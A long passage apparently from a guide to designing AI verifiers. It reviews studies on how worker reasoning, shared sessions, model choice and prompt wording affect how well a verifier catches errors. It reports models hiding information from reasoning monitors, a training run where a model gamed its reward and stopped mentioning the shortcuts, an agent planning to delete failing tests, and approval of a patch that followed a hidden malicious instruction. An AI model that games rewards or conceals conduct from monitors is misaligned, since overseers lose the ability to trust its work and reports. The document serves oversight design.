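Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning easily sways weak verifiers, while strong ones can partly use it as evidence. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the correct verdict 76.2% of the time with the reasoning, up from 63.4% without it. But 77% of the answers were wrong, so a verifier could raise its accuracy just by becoming stricter. The reasoning made two of the strong verifiers much stricter and the weak one much more lenient. None of the four had a higher d′, a measure of how well a verifier tells right answers from wrong ones, when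 it saw the reasoning. Declines of 0.1 to 0.3 could be chance, since only 116 answers were right.

The strictness also leads verifiers to reject right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 44% of the right answers after reading the worker's reasoning. One likely cause is that workers sometimes reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and a verifier that finds the fault may reject the answer too. The coherence of the reasoning also affected verdicts. When Tu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning with true but irrelevant facts, nearly all the verifiers rejected more answers, although the answers had not changed.

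Whether seeing the reasoning makes a strong verifier more or less likely to accept an answer also depends on which model wrote it. When the worker was DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, seeing the reasoning made every verifier more likely to accept its answers. A designer can't assume that a verifier that handles one worker's reasoning well will do the same with a more capable worker's.

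Seeing the worker's reasoning did help the weak verifier recognize correct arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 94% as the worker. As the verifier, it rejected 24% of the right answers without the reasoning and only 0.2% with it, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 95%. But it caught only 4 of the 30 wrong answers with the reasoning, compared with 18 without it. That might be a good trade if errors are rare and do little harm, but it defeats the purpose of a check meant to catch errors.

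### Do justifications help people?

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the worker's justification helps people judge its answers. The study used 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the worker's justification and eight others with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without it and 80.9% with it. The difference is only four judgments out of 152 in each condition, so the study does not show that justifications hurt, but it gives no sign that they helped.

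Three AI models judged the same answers, and their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they could read the justification. The starting accuracy was low largely because the researchers had chosen problems so that quick AI verdicts were wrong on about half of them. When the models could first write a short scratchpad of their own, they reached 85.0% without the justification and 90.8% with it, a difference of seven judgments out of 120. For these models, reading the worker's steps helped about as much as writing their own scratchpad.

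These figures complicate the case against showing explanations. A verifier that gives an instant verdict may gain a lot from seeing worked steps, particularly in mathematics, where it can check each one. The gain shrinks when the verifier works through the problem on its own, which it can usually do without seeing the worker's argument.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure of how well justifications help a reader spot errors. They first record whether a rater judges each answer correctly without the justification, which gives four groups:

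- wrong answers that the rater accepted;
- wrong answers that the rater rejected;
- right answers that the rater accepted;
- right answers that the rater rejected.

They then find the share of each group that a rater judges correctly when shown the justification, and average the four shares. A rater that gives random verdicts or accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the worker is.

On all five of their benchmarks, the most accurate workers tended to have some of the lowest scores. Training can also make errors harder to see. Justifications from one model, Tulu3.1-8B, led raters to reject 71.7% of the wrong GSM8K answers that they had accepted without the justifications. The share fell to 60.2% after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all responses more fluent, removing cues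 that could reveal a wrong answer.

Changing the style of the justifications or including calibrated confidence in them did not reliably help, but adding information from outside the original justification worked. For mathematics, the researchers compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out the inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added fact-checking results. A designer can supply the same kind of information directly by giving the verifier the source data or a second solution.

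### What reasoning can reveal

If the house-fund worker had failed to open the Chase account and guessed the Amazon total correctly, the log would show the failed lookup but might not show where the total came from. The worker might have said in its reasoning that it guessed.

Reasoning can also help the verifier judge intent. Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a folder. The command is the same whether the agent wants to clear out its own temporary files or get rid of tests that its code fails. The verifier might discover the difference by opening the folder, but it would find out much faster by reading a plan to remove the failing tests in the agent's reasoning.

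*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) measures how often reasoning reveals this kind of information. In five of its eight tasks, the worker receives a question along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, so copying the guess and solving the problem lead to the same answer. A verifier reads the reasoning and flags the run if the worker acknowledges the guess and relies on it.

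The score has to allow for runs in which the worker would have succeeded anyway. Let P₁ be the worker's success rate with the guess and P₀ its success rate without it. The smallest share of successes that must be due to the guess is

R = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

The score is the share of successful with-guess runs that the verifier flags, divided by R and capped at 1. For example, if the worker succeeds 80% of the time with the guess and 40% without it, R is 0.5. If the verifier flags 25% of the successful with-guess runs, the score is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

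Like a catch rate, this score means little alone, because the formula includes no penalty for flagging a worker that ignored the guess.

Wang and colleagues also told the worker not to reveal the guess. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small open model, the score was still 77.9% on logic problems, but only 54.4% on engineering and 40.8% on science. Even a worker told to hide something can give it away, although a larger model might hide it better.

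Evidence from training also supports this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the model sometimes took shortcuts to earn a reward without doing the task properly. According to figures from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's reasoning at the start of training mentioned all but 11.2% of these shortcuts. A verifier that read the reasoning might have caught the ones it mentioned.

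### When reasoning becomes weaker evidence

The model became less open about its shortcuts as training continued. Training in this run put direct pressure on the reasoning, so the model could avoid penalties by not mentioning its shortcuts. By the end, it left 36.4% of them unmentioned. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone judging progress from the reasoning alone would have thought the model was behaving better.

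In a comparable run without that pressure, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure was the cause. This was a single small run, and the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Still, if a verifier's verdict becomes a training reward and the verifier penalizes what it finds in the reasoning, the worker may learn to stop writing it down. A developer can reduce this risk by calculating the reward without the reasoning and checking the reasoning separately, in a way that does not affect the reward.

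Reasoning may also reveal less as models become able to do more computation without writing it down. Wang and colleagues studied looped models, which pass each word through the same layers several times and so do more computation that never appears as text. When they raised the number of loops in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four to eight and told it to conceal the guess, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science. Scores on the other tasks changed less or followed no clear pattern, and looped models as a group were not clearly harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size.

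According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. A designer who relies on reasoning therefore needs to retest how well it can be monitored when the worker changes, even if the new worker makes fewer mistakes. Reasoning that has been altered can also mislead a verifier, so the surrounding software should record the worker's reasoning directly and protect the record from changes.

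A worker's reasoning is better evidence for rejecting its work than for accepting it. If the worker writes that it will invent a figure because the lookup failed, the verifier has a specific reason to examine that figure. But reasoning that mentions no guess doesn't show that the worker did the lookup properly, because it may have left the guess out. If the worker writes that it checked something, the verifier still needs to find the check in the log.

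### Judging first and reading second

A designer can get some of the benefit of reasoning with less of the bias by having the verifier form a view before it reads the worker's case. The closest tested method is self-grounded verification, which Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, designed for agents that use websites, computers and robots. The verifier writes down what good work would look like before it sees what the worker did:

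1. The verifier receives the task and the first screenshot, but none of the worker's actions. It describes what a successful run should involve. If the task is to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, it might expect the worker to sort the results by price.
2. The verifier then receives the whole run, as a series of screenshots and actions, along with its own description. It compares the two and labels the run a success, a partial success or a failure. Only a full success counts as acceptance.

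Andrade and colleagues tested the method on about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks, VisualWebArena for websites and OSWorld for desktop software. The table gives results for four of the 14 verifier configurations, without the first step and then with it. The d′ and c values are calculated from the rounded rates.

| Verifier | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 4% → 8% | 1.50 → 1.79 | +1.00 → +0.51 |
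| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% → 54% | 8% → 11% | 1.25 → 1.33 | +0.78 → +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 6% → 12% | 1.68 → 1.88 | +0.71 → +0.23 |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 78% → 87% | 14% → 15% | 1.85 → 2.16 | +0.15 → −0.04 |

All four verifiers became stricter, which explains much of the increase in the catch rate. But d′ also rose by 0.1 to 0.3, so the method seems to have improved discrimination too.

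The order of the steps seems to matter more than the amount of thinking. On VisualWebArena, a verifier that reasoned step by step caught 47% of failed runs. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts raised this to 48%, and a longer thinking phase raised it to 55%. Self-grounded verification caught 71%, but the false rejection rate also rose from 10% to 16%. Some of those rejections may be reasonable. If the worker buys the first search result without comparing prices and it happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark accepts the run, but the verifier may reject it.

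The stricter verdicts also helped an agent complete more tasks. It completed 45% of VisualWebArena tasks alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary verifier, and 54% with feedback from one that used the two steps. Using the two-step verifier instead of the ordinary one raised token use from 1.5 to 2.2 times what the agent used alone.

These tests give only indirect evidence about explanations, because the verifiers saw actions and screenshots but none of the worker's written text. Many still accepted around half of the failed runs, so hiding the worker's explanation doesn't guarantee a strict verifier. A record of plausible actions may also make a result look right, and the verifier sometimes invented its own reasons to excuse a failure.

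Cai and colleagues tried a simpler approach, adding one sentence to the instructions of ten verifiers that were reading persuasive explanations. Telling the verifiers to be conservative about accepting the answer raised the catch rate by 25% in relative terms, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. From a starting catch rate of about 30%, these would be gains of roughly seven and four points. Verifiers still accepted right answers more often than they did with no explanation. However, the results varied widely. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's catch rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one.

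Instructing the verifier to answer first was a weak test of the idea. The prompt already included the explanation and allowed only a final verdict as output, so the verifier had nowhere to write down its own answer beforehand. A stronger test would use two calls. The first would omit the explanation, and the software would save the verifier's answer before making the second call with the explanation included.

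Some forensic laboratories follow a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner comparing a DNA trace from a crime scene with a suspect's sample analyzes the trace and records the findings before seeing the sample. The examiner must document any later change to that analysis. This makes it harder to interpret an unclear trace to fit the suspect.

Applied to the house-fund report, the procedure could work like this:

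1. The verifier reads the request and lists what the finished report must contain, including an Amazon total that matches the bank data.
2. It inspects the artifact, the environment state and the action log, and records a verdict on each requirement.
3. The software then gives it the reasoning. The verifier looks for specific statements that the other records would not reveal, such as an admitted guess, a skipped check or a plan to do something the user had not requested.
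4. It follows up each such statement in the records. It can turn a rejection into an acceptance only if the reasoning leads it to evidence that it had missed, such as a second bank account that explains a difference in the totals.

The last step protects against accepting a wrong total because the explanation is persuasive, and against rejecting a correct one because the reasoning is clumsy. If the user asked the worker to look the figure up and the worker admits to guessing, that may still be a problem, but with the process rather than the total. None of the experiments above tested this whole sequence, so a designer should compare it with a verifier that never sees the reasoning.

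Another option is to give the verifier an opposing view along with the worker's argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong worker model solved programming and logic problems and defended its answers to a weaker verifier, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree with the worker. In three of five pairings of worker and verifier, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in false rejections. In the other two, it had no measurable effect.

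The critic helped when it was better than the verifier at judging the answers and when the verifier checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the verifier did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a second argument is useful mainly when it gives the verifier something concrete to test, such as an input on which the code fails. A single critique produced most of the benefit, so the extra rounds of argument were not worth running.

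### Choosing an arrangement

The designer should leave out both the worker's explanation and its reasoning when the verifier is checking whether a result is correct and the other records can settle that. For example, the verifier can check the Amazon total against the bank data, and the worker's argument would add little except a risk of making the verifier lenient. Anthropic made a similar choice when it hid the agent's own text from the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code. If the verifier still accepts too much faulty work, more evidence supports having it write down its expectations first than showing it the worker's account.

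A few explanations are part of the deliverable, such as the steps of a mathematical proof or the argument in a report that must justify its recommendation. The verifier has to read these, because the conclusion alone gives it nothing to check. It should check each step or claim separately so that it doesn't overlook a weak one because the whole reads smoothly.

The reasoning is worth showing when the question is about intent or conduct, provided that training has not put pressure on the reasoning and tests show that the current worker still mentions what matters. It fits best in a separate check with a narrow question, such as whether the worker planned to bypass a restriction. A clean result should never count as approval of the work, because the worker may not have written the plan down.

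Many reviews need to answer both kinds of question. In these, the verifier should judge the result before reading the reasoning. This takes an extra call, which is easiest to justify when a missed error would be serious or when the worker could have reached a correct-looking result by improper means. The call is probably not worth the expense for cheap, reversible work that has a reliable test.

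## Separating the verifier from the worker

A verifier that never reads the worker's reasoning can still lack independence in other ways. It may share the worker's session, talk with the worker, or run on the same model. Giving the verifier a fresh session costs little, and ending its conversation with the worker saves money. A different model may know different things, but it still makes many of the same mistakes.

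### A fresh session

The simplest separation is to open a new session of the worker's own model, paste in the artifact and ask for a review. Song introduced this method in March 2026 as Cross-Context Review. To test it, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, including one that made a business-day calculator count Saturdays.

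The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, and a program matched its findings to the planted errors. F1 combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. The table gives the revised results.

| Review | F1 | Planted errors found | Findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 28.6% | 27.1% | 31.5% |
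| Worker's session, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Fresh session, artifact and original request | 23.8% | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Worker's session, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% | 21.0% |

Fresh review's only statistically significant lead is over a second review in the worker's session. The first version of the study claimed that fresh review beat all three alternatives, but it tested only the first run, in which fresh review scored 37.2%. Fresh review scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs. Song excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may never have been real model output. Including that run would make fresh review's lead look larger.

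Even the surviving result has other possible explanations. The prompt for the second review told the model that it might have missed something and should look at parts it had not mentioned before, which encourages weak findings. The fresh reviewers often wrote in English and the same-session reviewers in Korean. Because the matching program used Korean descriptions of the errors, the fresh reviewers may not have received credit for some errors they found. The experiment also cannot measure a false rejection rate, because every artifact contained errors.

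The fresh reviewer did no better when it also had the original request. This is weak evidence against supplying the request, because the difference is not significant. Also, a reader can spot many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, from the artifact alone.

There is stronger evidence that reviewing work in the session that produced it is harmful. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the work the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, a user presented a code patch to the model in a new context. In a second condition, the patch appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one response.

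The researchers ran each patch against tests to see whether it worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random broken one. AUROC was 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same response. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so the models became worse at telling the two apart, not just more lenient.

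Some effects on safety judgments were much larger. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when asked right after the leak. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently help.

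Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model it had written the work had little effect by itself. The leniency came from the work's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had in fact written the work. Deleting the author's name from the prompt is therefore no substitute for a new session. A designer who tests a verifier on another model's output, then has it review its own work in the same session, will probably overestimate its reliability.

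A related weakness affects models that are still writing an answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. If A is the share of cases in which the model still reached the right answer, its "self-correction blind spot" is

B = 1 − A(own reply) / A(user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28.4% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 64.5%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not use extended reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger closed model.

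The model was not asked to review anything in this test, so the result measures how often a worker corrects itself unprompted, not how well it reviews when asked. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models evidently could correct many of these errors but did not begin to do so on their own.

These errors were planted. Presenting errors as someone else's led the models to catch only 4.3% to 10.8% of those they had made themselves and left uncorrected. Tsui notes that the models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A new session removes the influence of the model's earlier turns, but the verifier still has the worker's gaps in knowledge. It may also still be too lenient toward its own model's wrong answers, as in the medical-image study described earlier.

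### Earlier reviews in the verifier's context

A verifier's session is no longer fresh once it has checked its first artifact. A pipeline may keep one verifier running through a queue of work, and may also ask it to repair the faults it finds. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether that history changes the next verdict. They gave a model a completed exchange in which it had checked one mathematical solution and then been asked to repair it. They then asked it to check a different solution, using the same wording in every condition. In the control condition, the earlier exchange was the same length but involved no checking.

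The earlier audit and repair lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control, across all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the instructions. For the main wording, the table compares verifiers with no earlier exchange to verifiers with an audit and repair in their context.

| Verifier | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
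| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% |

The verifiers became more lenient, as measured by the criterion c, in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these changes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′, which measures discrimination, remained significant. Most of the changes in d′ were slightly positive, and the test was only half as sensitive to d′ as to c, so a small gain in discrimination is possible.

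The leniency helped here because these verifiers were rejecting a lot of correct work, and false rejections fell by more than the catch rate did. But the benefit depended on how often they rejected correct work to begin with. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let the two Qwen models reason before answering, each falsely rejected only about 6% of correct work without seeing the earlier exchange. Seeing it still made them more lenient, but no longer measurably improved the average of their accuracy on correct work and on faulty work. A verifier that already misses too many errors would probably get worse.

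Ministral-3-14B's false rejection rate was 4.1 to 5.9 points lower after an episode with a faulty solution than after one with a correct solution. The other two models showed no consistent difference. The main effect may not apply to every verifier. Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers had excluded because its verdicts barely responded to changes in instructions, became 1.6 points more likely to reject correct work.

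A designer can avoid the problem by starting a new session for every item. If the verifier has to keep its history, for example because the items depend on each other, the designer should measure its error rates with a similar history in place. Repairs are best done in another session, so that the verifier does not start the next review with a record of its own fixes.

### Conversation between worker and verifier

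Letting the verifier ask the worker questions, which might clear up misreadings, led to worse reviews in the main version of Song's follow-up to Cross-Context Review. The test again used 30 artifacts, 150 planted errors and Claude Opus 4.6. The verifier reviewed the artifact in a fresh session and asked questions, the worker answered, and the verifier reviewed the artifact again. F1 was 0.303, compared with 0.376 for a single fresh review.

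With the extra round, the share of planted errors found rose by 0.08, but the number of findings that matched no planted error rose by 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5 per review. (Song's later paper reports that the follow-up showed no improvement in the share found, which doesn't match the follow-up's own figures.) The reviewers seem to have invented complaints once they had run out of real errors. Some also began to criticize the worker's answers instead of the artifact. In a pilot, telling reviewers to treat the answers as reference material and concentrate on the artifact helped only slightly, reducing unmatched findings from 11.4 to 10.5.

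The conversation may not be the main problem. F1 was 0.293 when the second round included the verifier's questions but not the worker's answers, and 0.263 when the second reviewer received only the artifact and the software pooled its findings with those of the first. Among the versions with a second round, F1 was higher when that round included more information. The follow-up is therefore better evidence against asking for another list of errors and adding it to the first than against having the worker answer a question.

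Separate reviews are more useful when the software checks them for agreement. Keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three fresh reviews gave an F1 of 0.393. This was only slightly better than a single review and took three times as many calls.

The follow-up has not had the same correction as the original study. In October 2026, Song still cited its first version and declined to rely on its conclusions. Its baseline is a particular concern because the F1 of 0.376 for a single fresh review is close to the 0.372 from the unusually good run that skewed the first version of the original study, and far above the revised average of 0.286. The two studies matched findings to errors differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. But if the follow-up's baseline also came from an unusually good run, the fall to 0.303 is overstated.

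Keeping the worker out of the review by default still makes sense. The worker's answers are explanations, which can make a verifier lenient, and the verifier can often answer its question by querying the records. If only the worker knows the answer, such as which of two bank accounts it used, the software can forward that one question to the worker. The verifier should then treat the reply as a claim to check against the log.

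### A different model

Song used the same 30 artifacts to test three reviewers from other developers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the same artifact-only prompt, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. None of these differed significantly from the 28.6% reached by a fresh session of the worker's own model. If a designer can run only one review, this experiment gives no clear reason to switch models and no support for switching to a weaker one.

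The case for using a different model is stronger when there are two reviews. One review by the worker's model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by the worker's model found 64. This could mean that different models notice different errors, or that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews helps separate these explanations. On the 29 artifacts with usable data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points is not significant, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's greater capability.

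The counts also leave out complaints about sound work. Any two reviews that differ will together find more errors than either does alone, but they will also produce more of these complaints. In a check on published results from another benchmark, Song found that mixed and same-model pairs caught almost the same share of errors (a difference of 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2). Mixing models raised the catch rate for one worker and lowered it for another, and the false rejection rate moved in the same direction each time, so mixing seems to have changed how strict the review was.

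Reviews by different models overlapped less than two reviews by the same model. Two fresh reviews by the worker's model shared 52% of the planted errors that either had found. When the second review came from another model, the overlap was 46% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower overlap is not always a good sign, since a reviewer that finds very few errors will also overlap less.

The better choice of reviewing model may depend on the kind of work. On code, the worker's model had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt and 37.2% when GPT-5.4 also saw the request. On technical tutorials, every version of the cross-model review beat every version of the same-model review. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each category has only ten artifacts, so the results support running a local comparison more than they support a general rule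 for choosing models.

A different model also makes its own errors. A keyword search classified 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 unmatched findings as stemming from the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer said a feature or tool the worker used did not exist. A verifier with older knowledge can reject correct work this way. Telling it to be careful won't help it recognize a product it has never encountered, but access to current documentation might.

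### How shared mistakes limit extra verifiers

Suppose two verifiers check the same work and either can reject it. A faulty item gets through only if both miss the fault. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and their misses are unrelated, the share of faulty work that both miss is

M = m₁m₂

If their misses are correlated, the share is

M = m₁m₂ + φ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

φ is the correlation between the two verifiers' misses across faulty items. To derive the formula, treat each verifier's result as a variable that is 1 when it misses the fault and 0 when it catches it. The chance that both variables are 1 is the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is φ times the product of the two standard deviations, each of which is √[m(1 − m)], where m is that verifier's miss rate.

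The table shows the combined error rates of two verifiers that each miss 10% of faulty work and reject 10% of correct work, assuming that their false rejections are as strongly correlated as their misses.

| Correlation φ | Faulty work that both miss | Correct work that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The second verifier removes nine tenths of the missed errors when there is no correlation, but only a little over half at φ = 0.4. Correlation also reduces the extra false rejections, but not by enough to compensate. At φ = 0.4, the second verifier raises false rejections from 10% to 15.4%. If work is rejected only when it fails both checks, the two columns swap, so at φ = 0.4, 15.4% of faulty work gets through and 4.6% of correct work is rejected.

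In Song's counts, the fresh review by the worker's model missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If these misses were unrelated, both reviewers would have missed about 54 of the same errors (150 × 0.627 × 0.573). They both missed 65, which corresponds to a φ of 0.31 in the formula. GPT-5.4 therefore caught 29 of the 94 errors that the first review missed, instead of the 40 expected if the misses were unrelated. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total found from 85 to only 87.

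Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a vote among their outputs. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of a missile-defense program written by students at two American universities. They ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

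The students had worked separately, so the shared failures did not require shared code. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, and people working alone can fail on the same ones. Language models can too, and they may also share training data and methods. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Better verifiers may therefore miss fewer errors, but the errors they miss may overlap more.

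The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. The figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

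Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation for each of the 36 pairs of models. The average was 0.391. The number of effective votes for k models with average correlation φ̄ is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄]

For nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, which means that averaging their nine votes leaves as much random variation as averaging 2.18 independent ones. Five models already had 1.96 effective votes. As the number of models grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ̄, so a panel of any size with the same average correlation would have fewer than 2.6.

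The majority vote of a nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct labels. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models gave the same label to 319 items, but 29 of those labels were still wrong.

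The figure of two votes does not transfer directly to the review of AI work. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. A second task, choosing the better of two responses, also gave 2.0 effective votes, but the models did not inspect files or logs in either task. The panel included older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini, so the label "frontier" overstates its strength. Effective votes apply to a panel that decides by majority, while a gate may reject work on a single objection. For such a gate, the share of faulty work that every verifier misses is more useful.

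The designer can easily get that number by running the candidate verifiers on the same faulty items and counting the ones that all of them accept. The count may show that a second model is worth its cost for one kind of work and nearly useless for another.

Changing what the second check does may lower the correlation between the checks' errors more than changing the model behind it. Two models that read only the house-fund report will both miss the wrong Amazon total, but a short program that compares the total with the bank data will catch the error. The program can fail too, perhaps by counting a refund as a purchase, but there is little reason to expect it to fail on the same reports as a model that reads only the report.

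## Wording the question and the form of the verdict

A verifier's error rates depend on what it has to write, even when the model and the evidence stay the same. In one test, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault it reported.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

That result comes from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program and asked whether the program met the requirement. The programs came in pairs, one correct and one buggy, from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked for a yes or no, a second also asked for a short explanation, and a third asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

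On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 26.2% with the first prompt to 58.5% with the second and 73.2% with the third. With the third prompt, it caught four more bugs than with the first but rejected 77 more correct programs, so J fell from 0.71 to 0.27. Most of the other models also became stricter, though not all did on every benchmark. Mistral Small 3.1 became slightly more lenient on HumanEval when asked for an explanation, and it missed 14.6% of the bugs instead of 6.7%.

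Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that the models wrote the fix in the same response as the verdict. The effect could therefore come from the longer output format, not from the prospect of having to repair the code.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models from six companies. It kept the original prompts, added Java versions of the HumanEval programs, and checked the benchmark's labels against stronger tests. The table gives average false rejection rates under different sets of labels.

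| Study and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original labels and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, labels corrected again after the experiment | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the audited labels, all six models still rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix. The rejection rate was 1.37 to 1.51 times the verdict-only rate, depending on the scoring, compared with 1.45 times in the original study. The absolute increase was much smaller than in the original study, at 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 6.7. That interval includes five points, which Farrag had chosen before the main run as the smallest increase that would justify switching prompts, so it is unclear whether the true increase reaches that threshold.

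Faulty labels inflated the measured rates. The MBPP test code defined its checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed. All 533 programs labeled correct passed this way, but only 507 passed when Farrag ran the checks. The 533 entries also contained only 91 distinct correct programs, so one wrong label could count against a verifier several times.

Farrag later found 79 programs that had passed the audit but failed on valid inputs. One MBPP program was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, although 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. When a verifier correctly rejected such a program, the benchmark counted it as a false rejection.

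Correcting these labels reduced the increase to 2.2 points. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a verifier had rejected. Defective programs that every verifier accepted could still count as correct.

But faulty labels don't explain most of the difference between the two studies. With the original labels and scoring, Farrag's models still rejected only about a third as many correct programs as Jin and Chen's. The cause is uncertain because the models, sampling settings and system prompts all differed, but more capable models may be part of it. In a small extension, the richer prompt raised false rejections by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

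The catch rate was about 99% whether or not the prompt asked for explanations and fixes, but they were useful. When verifiers correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, asking for explanations and fixes adds about two false rejections and yields about nine working repairs.

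That seems a good trade when a developer will read the review, but it has no benefit when software uses only the verdict. Software should not apply the fixes automatically. When verifiers rejected programs that the audit had labelled correct, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run. A designer could request the diagnosis and fix in a second call, after a rejection, so that the request can't influence the first verdict. Farrag suggests this but did not test it.

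### Putting the reasoning before the verdict

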